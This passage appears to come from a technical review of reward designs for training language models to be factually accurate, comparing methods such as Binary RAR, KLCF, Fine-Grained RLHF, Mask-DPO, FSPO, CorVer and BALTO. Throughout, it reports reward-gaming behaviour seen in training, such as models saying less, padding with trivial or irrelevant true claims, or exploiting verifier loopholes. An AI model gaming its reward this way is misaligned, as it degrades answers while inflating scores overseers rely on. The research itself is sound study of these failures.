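Binary RAR also has a loophole, because its verifier accepts invented details that the documents don't mention. The stored pages make such gaps more likely, since they match the dataset's answer and may not cover other claims the model makes. The final evaluation counted unsupported claims as hallucinations, so the large improvement on biographies suggests that the model didn't exploit the loophole much there. An answer of "I don't know" also earns a 1, which affects how often a model declines to answer.

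### Mixed results from other teams

Two later studies make Binary RAR's results look less certain. *Only Say What You Know* retests Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward on four models, using VeriScore's F1 averaged over five benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR raised the average from 65.63 to 65.76, and the VeriScore reward lowered it to 65.16. But on Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the average by more than six points.

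The different metric doesn't explain why the gain is missing on Qwen3-8B. If a model cuts its claims from 30.0 to 13.6 while keeping 8.6 correct ones, its precision doubles and its recall barely changes. With K set to 10, that would raise F1 from 0.44 to 0.73. In the rerun, F1 for biographies went from 39.90 to 40.05 out of 100. Differences in the training setup may be responsible, but the original improvement evidently doesn't appear every time.

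In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, which an answer earns only if every factual sentence has support. They also scored coverage against a list of key points that a good answer to each question should include. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21 to 41 percent, but coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The changes were larger in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, where the share of fully supported answers rose from 21 to 51 percent, coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.16, and the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs, this model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers that were too short to judge.

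Here the true content did disappear. One likely reason is that their reward rejects unsupported sentences, while Binary RAR rejects only contradicted ones, so each added sentence is riskier. The tasks also differ, and much of the improvement came from questions with a document attached. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1 percent of its answers were fully supported after training with any of the rewards in the study. At a 1 percent success rate, more than nine in ten groups of eight answers would contain no fully supported answer, so training on such prompts with this reward would teach the model very little.

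### Fewer claims, trivial claims and irrelevant truths

A reward based on the share of correct claims gives partial credit, so fewer groups end up with identical scores. But partial credit also gives the model more ways to raise its score without becoming more accurate. It can make claims too general to be wrong, write true claims about something else, or write fewer claims, since one true claim scores the same as fifty.

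Early in their experiments, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model give a detailed, almost entirely true answer that hardly addressed the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their reward, published in August 2025, has a term for each problem:

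$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu\, W.$$

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to catch irrelevant content. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term alone slightly favors longer answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but as a result an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being supported is above a cutoff, the current F/(T+1). For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the cutoff is 73 percent. The detail term lowers it to 72 percent with λ = 0.01 and to 65 percent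 with λ = 0.1. An all-or-nothing reward has a cutoff of 100 percent, so any uncertain claim lowers the expected reward.

They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and first fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers to 3,000 prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 4,000 more prompts, with four answers to each. The original VeriScore is too slow for this, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds per answer. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

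| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

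A developer who chose a model by VeriScore alone would pick the one trained for precision and detail, which had the highest precision and almost the fewest unsupported claims. That model also gave the least helpful answers. GPT-4o preferred them only 36.9 percent of the time, because the model had padded them with general statements that were true but irrelevant.

Adding the relevance term fixed most of this but lowered precision slightly. The version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present as their main result uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0. It still writes 23 percent more supported claims than the starting model, so in this setup its answers stayed informative without an explicit reward for detail. No human checked the answers, and VeriScore produced both the training reward and the final measurements, though it used different models for each.

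Wang and colleagues found the detail and relevance terms less effective when combined with their all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-4B went from 16.0 factual sentences per answer to 19.9, but it still covered less of the key points than the untrained model did. The DeepSeek model's answers shrank to 8.9 factual sentences. The Qwen3-4B result shows that a model can write more supported sentences without including the ones the question calls for. The experiment didn't test the original formula, which gives partial credit for precision.

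### KLCF: adding a reward for recall

A developer can discourage omissions directly by listing the facts an answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build such a list from what the model already knows, a method they call KLCF. Before training, they have the pretrained model answer each question. They then extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that are supported. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this leaves about 11 facts per question.

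During training, a small model compares each new answer with the list and marks every fact as consistent, contradicted or missing. Writing C, X and M for the three counts, the two scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{C}{C + X + M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + X}.$$

The list doesn't cover other claims in the answer, so another small model estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true. The truthfulness score is the average of these probabilities. In the main version, the factual part of the reward is one quarter recall, one quarter precision and one half truthfulness. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length. Because training needs no web searches, scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for a FActScore reward.

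The Curie answer shows how the rewards differ. Suppose the list has five facts: her birthplace, her birth year, the 1903 physics prize, the 1911 chemistry prize and her work on radium. Suppose the truthfulness model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each true claim and 0.3 to the false date. The language model could respond to the penalty by deleting the second sentence, adding six true claims about Warsaw, or correcting the date.

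| Factual reward | As written | Second sentence deleted | Six claims about Warsaw added | Date corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F/(T+1) alone | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KLCF without recall (⅓ precision, ⅔ truthfulness) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| KLCF | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Under Binary RAR, deleting the sentence gets the same reward as correcting it, so only the KL penalty favors keeping the information. F/(T+1) rewards correction more than deletion, but an answer that keeps the wrong date, "1910", and adds facts about Warsaw scores slightly higher than either. With KLCF's recall term, the corrected answer scores highest. Deletion still scores higher than leaving the error in, which is reasonable if the model doesn't know the right date.

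The experiments show a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and tested it on long questions based on Wikipedia. With FActScore as the reward, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47. With KLCF, precision rose to 0.60 and recall to 0.66. But a FActScore reward with an added term for the number of claims reached a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.62, so much of this gain doesn't require a list of facts.

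The balance between the terms affects both precision and recall. Training the pretrained model with the truthfulness score alone raised its precision from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered its recall from 0.66 to 0.37. Training it without that score raised recall slightly but left precision just below 0.44. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for covering key points written by stronger models. The number of factual sentences in its answers more than doubled, but the share of fully supported answers fell from 21 to 10 percent.

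The model that checked facts for KLCF's training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also graded the factuality of the final answers. Any systematic mistakes it makes would raise the scores without making the answers more accurate. The recall term also can't reward facts the pretrained model didn't mention, because the list leaves them out.

KLCF also gives the whole answer a single reward, which Li, Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest rewarding individual sentences or reasoning steps instead, although a missing fact would still have no token to penalize.

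## Does judging each sentence or reasoning step work better than judging the result?

Researchers were rewarding individual sentences two years before KLCF. In the Curie answer, a sentence-level checker would pass the first sentence and fail the second. The first sentence's eight tokens would avoid the penalty, but all 18 tokens in the second would be penalized, although only one is wrong.

### Fine-Grained RLHF: a reward after every sentence

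In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The preference doesn't record which part of the worse answer was bad. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead asked workers to highlight the errors. Each question came with passages containing the relevant facts, and the workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, claims that the passages contradicted or didn't confirm, and missing information.

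Wu and colleagues had two workers label the same 300 answers. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on which sentences contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore judged factual accuracy sentence by sentence. They judged relevance for each part of a sentence and completeness for the whole answer. Highlighting errors took about six minutes per question, as did collecting preferences.

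They then trained one reward model for each kind of error. The reward for the token at step t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{start}}}.$$

Here k is the kind of error, j is the segment of text, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. For facts, $R_k(j)$ is +1 if the reward model finds no error in the sentence and −1 if it finds one, with a weight $w_k$ of 0.5. The last term is the KL penalty. Counting only the factual reward, the Curie answer gets +0.5 at "1867" and −0.5 at "1910", and PPO's additional model passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. The −0.5 falls on the wrong date only because the date comes last. If the sentence had ended "in 1910 for isolating radium", it would have fallen on "radium".

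Wu and colleagues tested this on T5-large, a small model by current standards. According to their factuality reward model, 74.9 percent of sentences were free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1 percent after training on preferences and 81.6 percent after training on the three fine-grained rewards. This comparison favors the fine-grained method, because the same reward model supplied part of its training signal. But people who checked 200 answers also found fewer factual errors with that method. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5 percent of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5 percent.

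The reward model for facts classified 77.8 percent of sentences correctly. The one trained on preferences picked the answer people preferred 57.2 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. These figures aren't comparable, because the first model classifies single sentences and the second chooses between two answers. The completeness model also chooses between two answers, and it was right 70.9 percent of the time. This suggests that a specific question, such as whether an answer is complete, is easier to judge than overall quality. It doesn't show that sentences are easier to judge than answers, since completeness is a property of the whole answer.

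Removing one reward at a time showed how much they depended on each other:

| Rewards used | Segments without relevance errors (%) | Sentences without factual errors (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 78 |
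| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, it gave short answers that didn't draw on the passages and contained more factual errors than the starting model's. So a sentence-level reward for truth needs to be combined with other rewards, for much the same reason as the response-level rewards for precision did.

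The comparison with preference training changes both where the reward goes and how many reward models there are. In a test on toxic language, Wu and colleagues changed only where the reward went. They used the same classifier to score either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The toxicity of the worst of four samples averaged 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward, which also produced more fluent text. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the test measured toxicity rather than falsehood.

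### Mask-DPO: ignoring sentences with the wrong label

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w)}{P_{\text{start}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l)}{P_{\text{start}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The logarithm is again a sum, so DPO promotes every sentence in the preferred answer. If a checker prefers the Curie answer, with one true sentence out of two, to an answer with two false sentences, DPO makes "1910" more likely.

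*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the misleading terms from the sum. A hallucination detector, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected answer. Training then uses only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. In the example, this leaves the sentence with "1910" out of training.

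The Mask-DPO paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others. The share of sentences without hallucinations was 49.2 percent before training, 68.4 percent after ordinary DPO and 77.5 percent after Mask-DPO. However, ANAH-v2 graded these answers as well as the training data. When FActScore graded the same answers, ordinary DPO scored 23.4 percent and Mask-DPO 25.6 percent, so the advantage of masking shrank from about nine points to two.

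Masking also didn't stop the model from dropping true facts. On biographies, a task outside its training data, precision rose from 30.3 to 39.4 percent, but the average number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune applies ordinary DPO to pairs ranked by FActScore, so it penalizes the true sentences in rejected answers. It still kept more correct facts than masking did, an average of 15.9, with a precision of 38.0 percent.

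Sentence-level rewards can also be derived from preferences between whole answers. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the text up to the end of each sentence and treats the change in score as that sentence's reward. If all sentences had equal weight, the changes would add up to the score of the whole answer and the method would gain nothing, so the model learns a weight for each sentence. It picked the better of two answers 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for a response-level model and 76.4 percent for a token-level one. Qiu and colleagues then used the same sentence-level reward model to train a language model in two ways. The version trained with a separate reward for each sentence won 55.8 percent of comparisons against the version trained with the scores pooled into one reward.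 This agrees with the toxicity result, but the labels were about general quality, so it's only indirect evidence about truth.

### Process supervision in mathematics

The best-known comparisons of judging steps and judging results come from mathematics. *Outcome supervision* trains on a judgment of the final answer, while *process supervision* trains on a judgment of each step leading to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

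They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answers incorrectly, and trace error, the share of *correctly* answered problems in which human raters find at least one wrong step. To label steps, annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

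All the models in the table have 70 billion parameters. They generated 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer from these.

| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human step-by-step solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
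| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The type of supervision made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. Outcome supervision also required much less human labeling, only a few tokens per problem instead of a full solution. But the type of supervision mattered more for the correctness of the steps. After training on final answers alone, one in five correct answers relied on at least one wrong step.

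The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model, even though it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and that the outcome model therefore learned to check steps without step labels. The small differences in the last column are uncertain, since the 3.5 percent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5 percent depending on how one resolves disagreements between raters.

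In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found clearer evidence for process supervision. They had people check every step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier to predict those judgments. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8 percent over a verifier trained on final answers. The verifier rated finished solutions, so the result shows that step labels can train a better verifier. It doesn't show whether rewarding each step trains a model to write better solutions.

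### A correct step and a helpful step

Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes two methods, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that need only the final answer. The simplest version samples continuations from the end of a step and scores the step by the share that reach the right answer, much as in VinePPO.

That score measures whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. One of Uesato and colleagues' problems asks how many face masks a boy uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. A model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. A person would reject the second step, but sampling would give it a high score because most continuations from it would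 probably still reach 12. A step can also be correct without helping, such as working out that he uses 42 masks a week. And a correct step may get a low score because the model is too weak to finish the problem.

A developer who uses sampled scores as rewards must also choose between rewarding the success rate after each step and rewarding the change in that rate. Rewarding the success rate encourages padding. If the rate stays at 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7 in total and a ten-step solution earns 9. Rewarding the change avoids this because the rewards add up to the final result minus the success rate at the start, however many steps there are. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding the change, which is the advantage, leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, whichever model writes the continuations. They also prove that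 rewarding the success rate itself can lead to a worse policy.

### The case for judging only the result

Jia and colleagues' main theorem challenges a common reason for collecting step labels, which is that one verdict per answer contains too little information. Suppose a developer has N answers with only a total score for each, and wants to recover a reward for every step. The developer can choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. When that function predicts the average reward of a new policy, its error is at most on the order of

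$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

H is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy reaches some situation than the policy that produced the data does. Learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, so outcome supervision isn't fundamentally harder than step supervision. It may need more data, but the extra amount grows only as a power of H, not exponentially.

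The theorem is most useful when many different paths lead to the same situation, as in a board game. It is less reassuring for language models, because the situation is usually the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single situations then becomes as demanding as coverage of whole answers. If a new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely, it makes the full answer about 17,000 times more likely. C is then at least that large, and the developer needs thousands of times more data for the same guarantee.

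Practical objections have probably mattered more. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned mainly from rewards for final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a final answer in mathematics is easy to check and hard to fake, although the reward is sparse. A process reward model is itself learned, so it can be biased or overconfident, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that outside mathematics it often isn't clear whether a single step is correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard benchmarks.

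Some work replaces the learned judge of steps with a program. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou) does this for structured reasoning. LeanPRM labels steps using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then trains a verifier on those labels. No comparable program can check an arbitrary sentence about Marie Curie.

### FSPO: reversing the sign for false sentences

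Reasoning models made this question important for factual accuracy too. Li and Ng (2025) found in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that DeepSeek-R1 distinguished correct from hallucinated answers 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have R1's large-scale reasoning training. They examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

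FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me check". The response's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. GRPO turns this reward into one advantage for the whole response. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence, so that supported sentences always get a positive one and contradicted sentences a negative one. If a response's advantage is −0.58, its supported sentences get +0.58 and the rest keep −0.58.

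Because the rule changes only the sign of the advantage, training can reinforce a true sentence much more strongly in a terrible answer than in a decent one. The sentence gets +2 if the answer's advantage is −2, but only +0.1 if the advantage is +0.1.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2 to 58.4 percent. Accuracy rose from 48.0 to 83.0 percent at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, and from 65.2 to 89.5 percent on GSM8K. Much of this could come from reinforcement learning in general, so Li and Ng isolated the effect of sentence-level credit by also training with the same reward but without changing any signs. FSPO stayed ahead of that version throughout training, both in mathematics and in spotting hallucinated answers. However, a model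 that can spot hallucinations in someone else's text may still produce them in its own.

### CorVer: counting how often names appear together

Checking every sentence with a neural model is slow. CorVer, a method from *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), uses a much cruder signal. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and a program counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence scores −0.2 for no matches, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. CorVer adds this score to the rewards for a correct final answer and the right format, but only for the tokens of that sentence.

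The counts don't depend on what the sentence says about the pair. The false sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" would probably get +0.1, because Curie and the prize often appear together. The second sentence of the Curie answer would probably get 0, because its subject is "She" and CorVer skips pronouns. Still, the signal is informative on average. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24 percent of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81 percent of those with at least 20.

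CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other methods, including FSPO. On two Qwen3 models, it averaged 35.5 percent accuracy with less than two hours of training, compared with 32.0 percent and ten hours for FSPO. The other methods were designed for somewhat different tasks, so comparing versions of CorVer is more useful. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on five sets of short factual questions.

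| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.3 |
| Final answer and format only | 32.6 |
| With sentence scores, averaged over the whole answer | 35.5 |
| With sentence scores, credited to their own sentences | 37.7 |

This comparison changes the unit judged and the unit credited one at a time. Judging each sentence added 2.9 points, even though every token still received the same credit. Crediting each sentence separately added another 2.2 points, less than half of the combined gain. The result comes from one small model, but it is the most direct evidence so far that sentence-level credit helps with facts.

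The reasoning improved less than the answers. On 1,000 questions that require combining facts, the precision of the claims in the model's reasoning rose from 83.7 to 85.0 percent. The model also made slightly more claims per response, so it didn't gain precision by saying less.

### What carries over from mathematics to prose

Factual reasoning, like arithmetic, can reach a true conclusion through false steps. A model might reason that Curie won the physics prize in 1901 and the chemistry prize ten years later, and conclude that the second prize came in 1911. The first date and the interval are both wrong, but the errors cancel, so an outcome reward would reinforce both. Kim, Wang and colleagues warn in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) that training on outcomes alone can raise accuracy while the reasoning becomes less accurate or even contradicts itself. Their remedy checks the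 claims in the reasoning but adds the results to a single reward. Like CorVer's averaged version, it therefore judges the reasoning in finer detail than it assigns credit.

Uesato and colleagues expected this problem to be worse outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the final answer, which is why their outcome reward model could learn to check steps. In other domains, a bad step may even improve the measured outcome, as manipulating users can raise the satisfaction they report. The finding that outcome labels teach a model to recognize good steps is therefore one of the least likely to hold outside mathematics.

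Biographies also differ from calculations in having no final line that the other sentences support, so judging their sentences amounts to judging the result in smaller pieces. The sentences also depend less on each other. A model that gets Curie's birthplace wrong can still get her prizes right. Uesato and colleagues' labeling rule, which counts everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, makes sense for a calculation but would penalize true sentences in a biography. Scoring sentences by sampling continuations has a similar weakness when the reward requires the whole answer to be true. After one false sentence, no continuation can earn the reward, so the scores can't separate later true sentences from false ones.

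The evidence about human-readable reasoning applies better when a model reasons before giving a short factual answer, as in FSPO and CorVer. Even then, checking a step takes more work than in mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step-level judge for models that search for documents, and the judge must check both whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it.

Step scores can't reflect omissions, so those still need a separate judgment. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies step-level scoring to medical notes written by language models. In one flawed note, the step with an invented ibuprofen prescription scored 0.0067 out of 1. The note also left out a planned MRI scan, so the method lowered a completeness score for that whole medical problem.

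## Can a model be trained on which tokens are false?

A sentence-level judgment of the Curie answer still penalizes 17 tokens that contain no error. To penalize only "1910", a developer needs a program that finds the error and a rule that weights each token separately in training.

### From a claim back to its tokens

Evaluators usually reword a claim before checking it, which makes the error hard to find in the original answer. In BALTO, Li and colleagues avoid this by having a model quote the error. They give the model the answer and the document the answer should follow. The model lists the factual claims, compares them with the document, and copies out the smallest wrong piece of each false claim. The piece has to be a continuous stretch of the original answer, so a program can search for it. If an exact search fails, the program searches again, ignoring formatting, spacing and punctuation.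 Asking for the quotation adds about 0.12 seconds per answer.

Every token that overlaps the quoted piece counts as hallucinated. Tokens in supported claims count as faithful, and the rest are neutral.

Even when the error is quoted correctly, the penalty can fall on a token that isn't wrong. If a model writes "1910" instead of "1911" and its vocabulary splits "1910" into "19" and "10", both tokens are penalized because they overlap the error, even though the correct year also starts with "19".

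When the checker rewords claims, a program has to match them to the text approximately. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) extract claims one sentence at a time, so they know which sentence each claim came from. They then find the longest sequence that the claim and the sentence share in the same order, even if other words interrupt it. "Marie Curie was born in 1867" matches the first sentence of the Curie answer this way, despite the words "in Warsaw" in the middle.

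In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o return each claim with the stretch of text it came from, then correct the result with rules. For example, a program works through the sentence from left to right so that a claim about the second mention of a name isn't matched to the first. This method located about 98 percent of claims during training, and the program discarded the rest.

A trained detector can also score every token directly. Because false tokens are rare, a detector that approved all 26 tokens of the Curie answer would be right 96 percent of the time but would miss the error. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses precision, the share of flagged tokens that are really false, and recall, the share of false tokens that the detector flags. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a detector for answers based on retrieved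 documents, gives false tokens more weight in training to make up for their rarity. It also notes that human annotators usually mark whole spans, so neighboring tokens tend to get the same label. Such labels don't show where in the span the error began.

### BALTO's balanced weights

BALTO uses the labels to set each token's advantage directly. If an answer has N⁻ hallucinated tokens and N⁺ faithful ones, the token at step t gets

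$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is hallucinated,} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is faithful,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral.} \end{cases}$$

In the Curie answer, "1910" gets a weight of −1. Each of the 17 tokens in the true claims gets +1/17, or about 0.06. The eight tokens from "and" to the last "in" get 0. The weights add up to zero, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the answer as a whole.

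The balance is meant to keep the model from learning to say less, which could happen if training only penalized errors. It is also meant to keep the model from increasing its reward by adding safe facts, which could happen if every faithful token got +1. The Curie answer would then get 17 − 1 = +16 despite its error.

BALTO sets all of an answer's weights to zero when the answer has no hallucinated tokens. The model therefore learns nothing from a fully correct Curie answer, and "1911" gets a reward only if the same answer contains an error elsewhere. GRPO, by contrast, rewards "1911" whenever a correct answer is compared with false ones. BALTO relies on the probability taken from "1910" moving to something better, which is a reasonable assumption when the right date is in a document the model has just read.

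BALTO also learns from groups in which every answer is false, whereas GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward gets no signal from them. This matters in the financial data, where nearly every group contained an answer with a hallucination.

Li and colleagues' variance theorem supports BALTO less than it may seem to. It shows that BALTO's updates are less noisy than response-level ones when hallucinated tokens are few enough. But a response-level update estimates how to raise the expected reward, while BALTO's weights follow a fixed rule, so its updates can, on average, point in another direction. Low noise alone doesn't make an update useful, since an update of zero has no noise but leaves the model unchanged. The theorem also covers only the variation among answers with the same pattern of labels, before training clips and normalizes the updates.

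According to a second theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare false answer grows without limit as the model improves, but with groups of eight it can't exceed 2.65.

### What BALTO gained and lost

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with three other ways of using the same checker. The first was GRPO with a binary reward, given only to answers with no hallucinations. The second was GRPO with the share of correct claims as the reward. The third was FSPO, with its sign flips applied to claims instead of sentences.

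They used three measures. *Faithfulness* is the share of answers with no hallucinated claims. *Informativeness* is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The *Q-Score* is the product of the two. The table gives results, as percentages, for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with supplied documents, and FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions.

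| Training | RAGTruth: faithful | RAGTruth: informative | RAGTruth: Q-Score | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | FinLLM-Eval: informative | FinLLM-Eval: Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 100 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 100 | 34.6 |
| GRPO, binary | 89.8 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 |
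| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness and the highest Q-Score on both benchmarks. FSPO's answers kept more claims than BALTO's but contained hallucinations much more often. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO was barely more faithful than GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward, and most of BALTO's advantage over GRPO came from keeping more claims.

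The training still made the model say less. On FinLLM-Eval, 42 percent of the trained model's answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's. The drop in informativeness was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, and on two of its three tests the untrained model had the higher Q-Score (62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth, and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval). But the informativeness measure favors the untrained model, which scores 100 percent by definition. It also counts claims whether they are true or false, so an answer that drops one false claim and keeps nine true ones counts as uninformative.

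BALTO trains faithfulness to a document rather than truth, as the third test, ConFiQA, shows. ConFiQA's documents deliberately contradict known facts, and an answer is correct if it follows the document. BALTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this test from 70.6 to 80.2 percent, ahead of the other methods. The trained model was also more faithful on ConFiQA than Claude Opus 4.8 (97.5 percent versus 92.9 percent), although Claude did better on the financial questions.

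The same model checked claims during training and graded faithfulness afterward, which could inflate the scores. Some other measures don't depend on that model. On another benchmark, MT-RAG, word overlap with reference answers rose from 23.6 to 28.4 with BALTO and to 26.3 with GRPO using the share of correct claims. A separate judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave less uniform results. With Qwen3-4B on the financial questions, answers from the model trained on the share of correct claims had a win rate of 57.7 percent against BALTO's.

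To see which parts of the method mattered, Li and colleagues changed one at a time. These results are for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version | Faithful (%) | Informative (%) | Q-Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No reward for faithful tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
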